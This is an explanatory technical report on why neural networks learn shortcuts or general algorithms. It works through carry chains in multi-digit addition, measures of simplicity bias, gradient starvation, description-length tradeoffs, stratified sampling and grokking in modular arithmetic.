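# How simplicity bias and training-set sampling affect whether neural networks learn general algorithms or shortcuts

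## How a wrong rule can fit almost all the data

A neural network is a function that turns an input into an output using many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the right answers. For most tasks, many different rules would give the right answers on the same examples, and some of those rules fail on inputs that the examples rarely or never include. The rule the network learns depends partly on the choice of examples and on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained in the usual way to learn simple functions of the input first and often to rely on them alone.

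This problem is easy to study in the addition of long numbers. The method children learn at school works for every pair of numbers, but a much shorter method gives the right answer for all but a few percent of random pairs. We can use elementary probability to work out which pairs it gets wrong and how often they occur.

### Training, loss and generalisation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deep learning as passing data through layers of small processing units, where each connection between units has a weight that sets its strength. Each layer processes the output of the previous one. In an image network, early layers may respond to edges and later layers to whole faces.

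The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. For a network that predicts digits, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct digit. It is zero when the network is certain and right, about 2.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over all ten digits, and higher when it is confident and wrong. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so an unusual kind of example affects the weights only in steps whose batch includes it.

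Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads its input as a row of tokens, which in an addition problem are usually single digits and signs. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are the only parts of the transformer that can move information from one position in the row to another. The rest of the layer processes each position separately.

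The training distribution is the probability of each possible input appearing in training, and the test distribution is the probability of each appearing in the test. A network generalises inside the training distribution if it answers new inputs from that distribution correctly, and outside it if it also correctly answers systematically different inputs, such as longer numbers. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned their positions and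 ignored the shapes themselves. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original kind of picture, since the moons were smaller. Tests on such pictures could not distinguish either rule from the intended one, which was to classify by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. Here the word means any rule that fits the training data well but fails when the correlation it relies on is broken. A low-order heuristic is a rule that uses only a few parts of the input, or simple statistics of it, and is right on most but not all inputs. A general algorithm gives the right answer on every valid input, including kinds that are rare or absent in training. Geirhos and colleagues point out that to score well on average, a network needs only a function that is roughly correct on the inputs that carry most of the probability. In the stars and moons example, the shortcut had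 no exceptions in the training data. Addition is a subtler case because the training data does contain exceptions, but they are rare.

### Addition with a two-column memory

To add two numbers by hand, people start with the units column and work left. If a column's two digits sum to ten or more, the column produces a carry. If they sum to exactly nine, the column produces a carry only when it receives one. If they sum to eight or less, any carry it receives stops there. A carry chain consists of a column whose digits sum to ten or more and the unbroken run of columns immediately to its left whose digits sum to nine. Its length is the total number of these columns.

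*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses 381 + 619 = 1000 as an example of a carry chain of length 3. The units (1 + 9) produce a carry, and the tens (8 + 1) and hundreds (3 + 6) pass it on. The leading 1 of the answer therefore depends on the units, three columns away. This is hard for a transformer that writes its answer from left to right, because it must determine the leading digit before it has written any of the others. If it writes the units first, it can work out the carry into each column from the answer digit and operand digits in the previous column, which makes the task much easier.

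Now take a heuristic that looks back only two columns. To find an answer digit it adds the two digits in that column and then decides whether a carry arrives from below:

- If the next column down sums to ten or more, a carry arrives. If it sums to eight or less, none does.
- If that column sums to nine, the rule looks one column further down and expects a carry only if the sum there is ten or more.
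- If the second column also sums to nine, the matter is still undecided, and the rule assumes no carry.

The rule gets 45 + 55 right because the units produce a carry, the tens pass it on, and the rule uses both columns. On 381 + 619 it gets the units, tens and hundreds right (all zero), but the two columns just below the thousands each sum to 9, so it carries nothing into the thousands and gives 0000 instead of 1000. It fails on exactly those problems that contain a carry chain of length 3 or more, always by missing a carry and never by adding a false one.

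In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads on five-digit addition, then analyzed how it worked. Their pseudocode for its method is the two-column heuristic. The network adds 45 + 55 correctly but is unreliable on 445 + 555. The rarity of long carry chains alone may not explain this, because Quirke and Barez had already increased their share of the training data. They suspect the network was too small for the full computation.

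### How often the heuristic fails

A random column can hold any of 100 equally likely pairs of digits. Ten of these pairs sum to nine (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0), so a column sums to nine with probability 0.1. Of the other 90, half sum to ten or more and half to eight or less, so a column produces a carry with probability 0.45.

An answer digit comes out wrong when the two columns below it both sum to nine and a carry arrives underneath them. For the chance of that carry, Diaconis and Fulman (2008), in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, give a formula that reduces, for two decimal numbers, to ½(1 − 10^−j) after j columns: 0.45 after one column, 0.495 after two, and ever closer to one half after that. A digit with enough columns below it is therefore wrong with probability

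0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The chance of a carry stays just below one half however long the numbers are, so in the undecided case, assuming no carry is right slightly more often than assuming a carry.

A problem counts as wrong if any digit is wrong. In a ten-digit problem, a chain of length 3 can start in any of the lowest eight columns, and at each start it has probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. Adding up the eight gives

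8 × 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

This sum counts problems with two such chains twice. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, define carry chains in the same way for binary numbers and give an exact formula, which works for decimal numbers once the decimal probabilities replace the binary ones. There are 15 ways to place two separate blocks of three columns among ten, and 4 ways to place three, so the exact figure is

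0.036 − 15 × 0.0045² + 4 × 0.0045³ = 0.0357, or 3.57%.

Counts from samples agree with the formula. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that chains of length 4 occur in about 8.3 of every 10,000 random five-digit sums, where the formula gives 8.6. For 50-digit sums, it reports that lengths up to 4 account for 0.998 of the probability, which matches the formula. Using longer numbers therefore adds surprisingly few long chains.

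Suppose the task and the heuristic stay the same, but someone picks the problems so that the longest chain is equally likely to have any length from 0 to 10. The heuristic is right for lengths 0, 1 and 2 and wrong for the other eight, so it now fails on 8/11 of the problems, about 73%.

The same calculation works for a rule that looks back any number of columns and assumes no carry if those columns don't determine it. The table's single-digit figures apply to digits with enough columns below them.

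| Columns the rule looks back | Wrong digits, random problems | Wrong answers, random 10-digit problems | Wrong answers, longest chain uniform from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores carries) | 50% | 99.7% | 91% |
| 1 | 5% | 35% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.31% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.005% | 0.027% | 55% |

On random problems, each further column of look-back removes about nine tenths of the remaining errors, and the loss falls in the same way. A network could follow the two-column rule and, in the undecided case, give half its probability to each of the two possible digits. That case comes up for one digit in a hundred, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, each time, so the average loss is about 0.007 per digit. A network that guesses all ten digits with equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so a better rule could lower the loss by only another 0.3% of this starting value. When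 all chain lengths are equally common, however, each further column fixes the same share of the problems, one eleventh.

### Strata and ways of sampling them

A stratum is a group of inputs that share a property that affects difficulty, in this case the length of the longest carry chain. Natural sampling draws each training input independently from the usual distribution, so strata that are rare in that distribution are also rare in the training set. About 96% of random ten-digit problems have a longest chain of 1 or 2. A million such problems would include about twenty with a chain of 6 or more, and almost certainly none with a chain of 10.

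Stratified sampling first picks a stratum, with a set probability, and then picks an input from within it. It is balanced when all strata are equally likely, as in the uniform mixture in the table. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on a very similar one. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a milder version, in which 60% of the training questions favour known rare cases and the other 40% stay random. According to the paper, the class with the deepest carries makes up about 3 in 10,000 random ten-digit questions. Reweighting leaves the sample as it is and multiplies the loss of some examples by a larger factor. A curriculum changes the training distribution over time according to a plan, for instance from short chains to long ones.

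For many tasks, the choice of strata is less obvious than for addition. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studies four-digit multiplication and stratifies problems by the number of answer columns that receive a carry, from 0 to 7. Its training data oversamples the rare counts so that each is well represented. Even for addition, the conventions differ. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) counts only the columns that sum to nine, so a chain of length 5 as defined in this report contains a run of 4 by that paper's count.

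The same study trains on 20,000 random additions of 32-digit numbers and stratifies only a test set, which has 500 problems for each minimum run length. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) also includes a test set with at least 500 examples of each chain length, because random sampling would almost never produce the long ones. A stratified test reveals failures or abilities that an average over random problems would hide, though it cannot change what the network has learned.

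### What even sampling leaves open

When training data is sampled evenly, the two-column heuristic's error rate of 73% leaves a large loss for gradient descent to reduce. The network could reduce it by learning the general algorithm, but it could also learn to look back three columns, then four, and so on up to the longest chain in its training data. Or it could lack the capacity to do any better than the heuristic, as Quirke and Barez suspected of their network.

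A rule that looks back ten columns agrees with the general algorithm on every ten-digit problem, so no test on ten-digit numbers can distinguish them, even if the test is balanced. They first give different answers on eleven-digit numbers. Addition is an easy case because researchers know where to look for the difference. More generally, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that two models with identical behaviour may carry out very different computations, one robust and the other relying on a brittle shortcut. To tell them apart before the shortcut fails in use, researchers need to examine the network's internal states and intervene on them, as well as count its correct answers.

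## Why gradient training learns simple rules first

On random addition problems, a network that has learned the two-column heuristic gains very little by going on to learn the general algorithm. That small gain explains why the network might stop at the heuristic, but not why it learns the heuristic first. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, but which of two rules counts as simpler can depend on the measure, and researchers use at least five.

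### Measures of simplicity

A feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the answer. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier's decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible using that feature alone. Fewer pieces mean a simpler feature. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero on a line and all negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If they alternate in five slabs along the line, it needs four. The paper's everyday example is telling white swans from bears. Colour gives an almost linear rule that works on everything except polar bears, while shape gives a much more complicated rule that is nearly always right. Like the two-column heuristic, the colour rule fails only on a rare kind of input.

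Another measure of simplicity is polynomial degree. Any function of bits can be written as a polynomial, whose degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term. Copying a single bit has degree 1. The AND of 20 bits, which is 1 only if all of them are 1, is their product, so it has degree 20. Abbe and colleagues (2023), whose work Zhou and colleagues discuss, proposed that transformers learn the lowest-degree function that agrees with the training set.

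Carrying has a neat form on this measure. Number the columns below an answer digit 1, 2, 3 and so on, moving right. Let g be 1 for a column that sums to ten or more and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 for a column that sums to exactly nine and 0 otherwise. The carry into the answer digit is then

g₁ + p₁g₂ + p₁p₂g₃ + p₁p₂p₃g₄ + …

At most one of these terms can equal 1, because a column that sums to nine cannot also sum to ten or more. The two-column heuristic is g₁ + p₁g₂, which has degree 2 in these column values. Looking back one more column adds a term one degree higher, and the general algorithm needs all the terms.

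Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, describe the distributional simplicity bias as a tendency to learn low-order statistics of the data first and higher-order ones later. For images, the average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, and the way two pixels vary together is a second-order one. For text, the order rises from the frequencies of single tokens to those of pairs and then longer groups. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, similarly count how many tokens interact at once. By this count, even adding two digits without a carry is not especially simple. If you know only one of a column's two digits, every answer digit is still equally likely (except at the very front of the answer), so statistics on pairs of tokens don't help.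 The pattern appears only in statistics that include all three tokens, the two digits being added and the answer digit.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write a rule down. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compressing the training labels. The compressed version contains the rule plus corrections for the labels it predicts badly. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, for instance, "red means a small number" takes fewer bits to write down than a rule based on the digits' shapes, but it may need more bits for corrections. Since no general method can find the shortest description of a rule, Marty and colleagues estimate its length by training networks on growing amounts of data and adding up the excess loss. A rule therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

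### Programs a transformer can run

Zhou and colleagues count a task as simple for a transformer if a short program in a language called RASP-L solves it. They made RASP-L by restricting RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, to operations that they expect a transformer to learn easily. Each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one layer, and programs have no loops or branches because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Programs can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they cannot do other arithmetic on positions.

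Counting from one number to another is easy. The program finds the start and end numbers, reads the last number written, and writes the next one unless it has reached the end. The same few steps work however long the count is. Addition is harder, partly because the program must find the two matching digits for each answer digit. The program also has to be much longer if it writes the answer starting from the leading digit instead of the units digit.

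The RASP generalisation conjecture states that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance on a task is likely to succeed on longer inputs than it saw in training if three conditions hold:

1. Realisability: a single transformer can represent the correct rule for inputs of every length.
2. Simplicity: that rule can be written in RASP-L.
3. Diversity: the training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program agrees with the task on the training distribution but fails outside it.

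The experiments of Zhou and colleagues fit the conjecture well. Transformers trained on counts of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on counts of up to 150. When every training count had the same length, which breaks the diversity condition, they did not generalise to other lengths at all. Addition and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even) have no simple RASP-L program in their standard formats, and accuracy on both tasks was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

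One experiment distinguishes a preference for short programs from a preference for low-degree polynomials. A transformer was trained to compute the AND of 20 bits. Half the training inputs were all ones, and the other half had a single zero among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test, any zero appeared only among the last five. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data ignores those five bits, so it would always answer 1 and score 50%. The transformer scored 100%. Zhou and colleagues explain that searching the whole input for a zero takes one line of RASP-L, and ignoring the last five bits would make the program more complicated. They add that the result does not hold for plain networks without attention, so what counts as simple depends partly on the architecture.

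The conjecture is about how a trained network behaves, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the network's weights resemble the program. They also think that finding the shortest program for a given training set is probably intractable, so nobody can say in advance how diverse a training set for addition needs to be.

### Why strongly correlated features grow first

The measures describe which rules a network tends to prefer. To see why gradient descent prefers them, take a very small model that predicts the carry by giving each term of the formula above its own weight, with every weight starting at zero. At the start it gives a carry a probability of one half on every problem. Whenever one of the terms equals 1 there really is a carry, so the prediction is too low by one half. The push on each weight is this error times the share of problems in which its term equals 1:

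| Term | Share of random problems | Initial push on its weight |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| p₁g₂ | 0.045 | 0.0225 |
| p₁p₂g₃ | 0.0045 | 0.00225 |

All three terms are equally reliable signs of a carry. The model learns g₁ first only because it is more common, and the initial gradient for each further column is a tenth of that for the column before.

Networks with more than one layer exaggerate such differences. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. Each hidden neuron has incoming weights, which set the pattern it responds to, and an outgoing weight, which sets its effect on the answer. Each grows at a rate proportional to the other's size and to the correlation between the neuron's response and the correct label, so both grow exponentially, at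 a rate set by that correlation. If two neurons start at size 0.001 and one has half the correlation of the other, the weaker one reaches only about 0.03 by the time the stronger one reaches 1. Smaller starting weights widen the gap.

Earlier proofs of simplicity bias mostly assumed data that a single flat boundary can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved, for general datasets and under mild technical conditions, that a few directions dominate the network in the early and middle stages of training, and that these directions do not depend on how many hidden neurons it has. Their result for the end of training is narrower and covers data in which positive examples cluster to the east and west and negative ones to the north and south, so that no straight line separates them. They proved that a wide network trained on this data ends up with only the four cluster directions, assuming that a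 network with just four neurons converges in a particular way. Their experiments support this assumption, but they did not prove it. In a test with 4,096 neurons, nearly all of them lined up with the four directions.

A similar effect delays the learning of rules that combine many tokens. Rende and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer whose attention pattern doesn't depend on the input. Its last layer acts directly on the input tokens, so correlations between pairs of tokens affect that layer's gradient from the first training step. To represent an interaction among three tokens, the model must multiply weights from two layers. While both layers' weights are close to zero, the gradient on the earlier layer is too, so that layer's weights barely grow until the last layer has learned something.

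They then trained a three-layer version on artificial sequences in which tokens interacted only in groups of four. The loss stalled at the level of the best possible pairwise model, then at the level of the best three-token model, before falling to the level of the true four-token model. The layers began to change in a matching sequence, from last to first.

### Evidence from images and text

Belrose and colleagues looked for the same order in image classifiers. They edited photographs so that the averages and pairwise statistics of the pixels matched those of a different class, such as giving pictures of airplanes the statistics of birds. A network that relied only on those statistics should classify the edited airplane as a bird. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class, compared with 10% for random guessing.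 By the end of training, the figure had often dropped below 10% because the networks now relied on higher-order features.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. Loss reached a low point first on the single-token text and slightly later on the paired text, both within the first few hundred training steps. Loss on both then rose for a while before falling again, most clearly in the larger models, apparently because the models had learned to infer a passage's statistics from its earlier tokens.

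Rende and colleagues found a similar result with a standard transformer trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text. They tested it on artificial copies of the data that kept only interactions between words up to a certain order. For about the first 20 passes through the training data, the model's loss was nearly the same on all the copies. After about 60 passes, it had stopped improving on the low-order copies but was still improving on the high-order ones.

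In these experiments, the networks learned simple statistics first and then more complex ones. Low-order statistics leave much of natural text unpredicted, so the loss could still fall a lot after the networks had learned them. Networks behave differently when learning a simple feature removes almost all of the loss.

### Gradient starvation

For a yes-or-no task with the logistic loss, the margin m of an example is the network's output, counted as positive when it favours the correct answer and negative when it favours the wrong one. The example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by

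σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + eᵐ).

Under logistic loss, the gradient with respect to an example's margin has magnitude 0.5 when the network is undecided, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It is 0.993 at a margin of −5, where the network is confidently wrong. Suppose an image contains both a simple and a complex feature that predict its label. Once the network classifies the image confidently using the simple feature, the image contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so training on it barely strengthens the complex feature.

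*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its theoretical example, which resembles the case of rare inputs, every member of a class has one feature and only a fraction also have a second. The common feature slows the learning of the rarer one because the network already uses it to correctly classify the examples that have both. In an experiment where the training photographs of dogs were brighter than those of cats, the network learned to classify by brightness alone.

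Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked, in a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model. In a small demonstration, they trained a network with 500 hidden units on two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network relied only on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

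Penalising large outputs, instead of large weights as is usual, restored the curved boundary. This penalty prevents the network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature, so examples it already fits continue to contribute to the gradient. The result is some evidence that overconfidence kept the network from learning the other coordinate.

### How completely networks ignore complex features

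Shah and colleagues measured how much a network relies on a feature by randomly shuffling that feature's values among the test examples. This breaks the feature's link with the label and leaves everything else unchanged. The network was ignoring the feature if performance stays the same, and depended on it if performance falls to the level of guessing.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with one linear feature and many five-slab features, each sufficient on its own for perfect classification. They measured how well a network's outputs ranked positive examples above negative ones, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the five-slab features at once left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the five-slab features, and reached 100% accuracy with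 them after Shah and colleagues removed the linear one.

The same thing happened with images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy using the photograph alone.

Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network on a ten-class version of these stacked images, then tested how much information about the photographs remained in its last layer. Using that layer, a simple classifier could identify at most about 45% of the photographs when the digits no longer matched them. The same kind of network reaches about 90% when trained on the photographs alone. Between passes 64 and 256 through the data, the simple classifier's accuracy fell by a further 8 percentage points with a small penalty on its weights. Without the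 penalty, its accuracy did not fall, but it needed much larger weights. This may mean that the information was still present in the network but had become very faint.

How useful a feature is and how easily a network can extract it are separate properties. According to Shah and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that training can make a network rely more on useful features that can already be partly read from the untrained network.

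In the experiment by Shah and colleagues that is closest to the addition problem, the linear feature predicted the label correctly for only 95% of examples, while a set of seven-slab features did so for all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data. A search over learning rates and other settings did not change this, though Shah and colleagues caution that some other setting might have worked. Here the simplicity bias made the networks worse on ordinary test data as well as on unusual inputs. Accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The linear feature alone cannot explain this, so the networks had presumably fitted most of its exceptions individually.

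### Why many settings of the weights give simple functions

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on gradient descent, is that random weights produce some functions much more often than others, and the common ones tend to be simple. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, each either −1 or 1, and outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. If you draw w₁, w₂ and b from the same normal distribution, each function that depends on at most one input has a probability of about 10.8%, compared with about 4.4% for each function that the unit can compute using both inputs, such as AND.

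Belrose and colleagues summarise work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), who estimated how likely random weights are to produce each function that fits the training data perfectly. These estimates correlated well with how often ordinary training found each function. Belrose and colleagues also cite Chiang and colleagues (2023), who found that networks still generalise when their weights are chosen without gradients, including by plain random sampling. The network's architecture therefore seems to account for part of the simplicity bias. This explanation covers which function a network ends up with, but not the order in which it learns things.

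### How the amount of data changes the preferred rule

In the account of Marty and colleagues, the learner prefers the rule with the lowest total cost:

bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example.

The extra bits measure how much worse the rule's predictions are than the best possible ones. With few examples, the length of the rule matters most, so a short, crude rule gives the shortest total description. As examples are added, the crude rule's mistakes add more bits, until a longer, more accurate rule gives a shorter total. The switch happens when the number of examples equals the difference between the two rules' description lengths divided by the bits the more accurate rule saves per example.

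Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured handwritten digits. Networks had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, and its colour was a simpler but less reliable clue. As the theory predicted, networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on large ones relied on shape.

More data did not always help. In another version, each image also carried one of many small watermarks that predicted the label very well, but only in the training conditions. Learning all the watermarks took many examples, so networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks with more data. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

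The agreement is impressive, but it comes from one family of artificial images with easily separated features. A rule's complexity is also estimated from how quickly networks learn it, so the theory can predict when a network will switch between rules but doesn't explain why networks learn one rule more easily than another.

The same arithmetic applies to addition. When two columns don't determine the carry, a two-column rule that gives both possible digits equal probability wastes one bit. This happens on about one in a hundred of the answer digits with more than two columns to their right. A ten-digit problem has eight such digits, so the rule wastes about 0.08 bits per problem. A three-column rule wastes about 0.007. If each further column of look-back took, say, 1,000 bits to describe, the three-column rule would save more bits than it added after about 14,000 random problems, and the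 four-column rule after about 160,000.

The general algorithm might not take that many more bits, though. If it also took only 1,000 bits more than the two-column rule, it would make up for those extra bits after 12,500 problems, and the learner would skip the three-column rule. Whether a network learns one column at a time or goes straight to the general algorithm therefore depends on how many bits that algorithm takes for the network, which nobody has measured for addition.

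### Rules that fail only on rare inputs

The measures imply different endpoints for training on random sums. Measured by polynomial degree, a rule that looks back fewer columns is always simpler. A rule that looks back seven columns fails only on chains of length 8 or more, and about seven in eight random samples of a million ten-digit problems contain no such chains. The lowest-degree rule that fits one of these samples would be no more general than the seven-column rule.

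The ranking could reverse if simplicity is measured by program length. A program that handles carries of any length may be shorter than one that looks back exactly seven columns, just as the program that searches all 20 bits for a zero was shorter than the one that searches 15. A transformer could then learn the general algorithm without seeing a carry chain of length 8. This is less likely when answers are written from the leading digit, because the general program is long.

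Strictly speaking, the two-column heuristic can't be the final result under either measure, because both describe networks that fit their training data, and a large random sample contains thousands of problems that the heuristic gets wrong. The gradient argument is more useful for networks that haven't yet fit their data. Starvation doesn't completely remove the influence of the exceptions, because an example that the heuristic gets confidently wrong still contributes to the gradient at nearly full strength. Their total contribution is small because they are rare. In a batch of 128 random ten-digit problems, about four or five contain a chain of length 3 or more, and only about one batch in 350 includes a chain of length 6 or more.

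Even so, the remaining gradient does not necessarily lead the network towards the general algorithm. A network can also lower its loss on a rare training problem by memorising the answer, as Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done with the 5% of examples that the simple feature misclassified.

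## When the network memorises before it generalises

Networks trained on addition modulo 97 often memorise the training answers first and learn the rule many thousands of training steps later, if they learn it at all. The rule is to divide the sum by 97 and take the remainder, so 60 + 50 gives 13. This order is odd for a learner that prefers simple functions, because the rule fits on one line and a table of answers is much longer. Each answer is one of 97 numbers and takes about 6.6 bits to write down, so a table of answers to 1,882 problems takes about 12,400 bits. The rule may take many more bits to express in a network's weights, but it stays the same length as the table grows with each new example.

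### Grokking in modular arithmetic

In 2021, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic. They found that test accuracy could stay near chance long after a network had fitted its training data and then rise abruptly to nearly 100%, which they called grokking.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) reproduced the effect on addition modulo 97. They trained a two-layer network on 20% of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible problems and tested it on the rest. In one run, the network answered every training problem correctly after 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy was then about 20% and didn't pass 99% until step 33,000.

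The length of the delay varies widely, even between runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Of five such runs, four had delays of between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised after 400,000. Settings unrelated to the data also matter. A four-layer network failed to generalise in all five runs with one combination of width, learning rate and weight penalty, and succeeded in all five with another. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a particular choice of training examples caused or prevented grokking.

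### Why the table has a head start

Description length is a property of the finished solution, but each step of gradient descent depends only on what lowers the loss next. Memorising one answer lowers the loss on that problem whether or not the network has memorised any others, so training can improve thousands of table entries in parallel. The parts of a general rule, however, may lower the loss very little until they are all in place. This is sometimes called the low-hanging fruit argument.

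Sparse parity is an extreme example. Suppose the input has 40 bits, and the task is to decide whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. There are 9,880 ways to choose three bits from 40, so naming the right three takes only about 13 bits, while a table of the labels for 1,000 examples takes 1,000 bits. But a network that has found two of the three relevant bits does no better on new inputs than one that has found none, so it isn't rewarded for partial progress.

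In *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla studied grokking in two-layer networks trained on sparse parity. According to Gning and Dohmatob's *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), Merrill and colleagues linked the delay in generalisation to competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues write in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that the sparse subnetwork in this study grew during grokking and was responsible for the outputs that generalised.

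Modular addition shows the same pattern. Varma and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues (2023), who found that networks solve it with a circuit that uses sines and cosines. The circuit grew smoothly and kept growing long after training accuracy reached 100%, so the sudden jump in test accuracy hides a gradual change inside the network.

Ordinary addition is a less extreme case than parity, because each extra column of look-back improves accuracy on its own. By the low-hanging fruit argument, a network trained on random sums should therefore learn the two-column heuristic early. After that, looking back one more column can only help with the few problems the network still gets wrong, and it could memorise those instead.

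The argument explains why the network memorises first, but not why a network that already fits its training data would later replace its memorised answers with something else.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

When training accuracy reaches 100%, the loss is still above zero, and the network can lower it by becoming more confident. This usually requires larger weights. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours smaller ones. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. Under weight decay, a network can lower its total loss by strengthening a more efficient circuit and weakening a less efficient one, even when both give the right answer on every training example.

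They tested this reasoning in a minimal model that learned how strongly to use each of two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Grokking appeared when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. When the general table was less efficient, the model never adopted it. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the delay before generalisation disappeared.

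Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. A general circuit already gives the right answer on a new example, so its weights don't need to change, but a memorising circuit needs larger weights to store the new answer. The memorising circuit should be more efficient with very few examples, and the general circuit should be more efficient with enough of them. Varma and colleagues call the point where the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

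Here is a toy version with invented numbers. Let the cost of a circuit be the sum of squared weights it needs to produce one unit of output. Memorising costs m = 0.04 per training example, and the general circuit costs g = 50 however many examples there are. Suppose also that doubling a circuit's weights doubles its output. If the general circuit supplies a share s of the output and the memorising circuit supplies the rest, the total cost is

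g s² + M (1 − s)²,

where M is m times the number of examples. The cheapest share is s = M / (M + g).

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of general circuit | General circuit's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 1,250 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

On a new problem, the general circuit favours the right answer and the memorising circuit favours a wrong one, so the network's answer depends on which circuit contributes more to the output. Test accuracy therefore jumps from very low to very high at around 1,250 training examples, even though the circuits' shares of the output change gradually. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalties on both circuits by the same factor, so it does not change the critical size. In deeper circuits, output grows faster than the weights do, and the solution with the lowest penalty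 may use only the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues proved that, in their minimal model, the network may use both circuits or only the more efficient one.

Researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To measure how large the weights must be for memorising, they gave some networks random labels, which can only be memorised. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same output, while networks that had learned the general circuit did not.

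The theory also predicts that a network should lose its general circuit if its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the problems until the networks had generalised, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of weight decay did not affect this threshold. The second stage contained no new examples, so removing old ones was enough to change the final solution.

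They expected some networks trained on close to the critical number of examples to end up with a mixture of memorisation and generalisation. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. Six runs out of 200 is weak evidence for a stable mixture, though the theory did not strictly require one.

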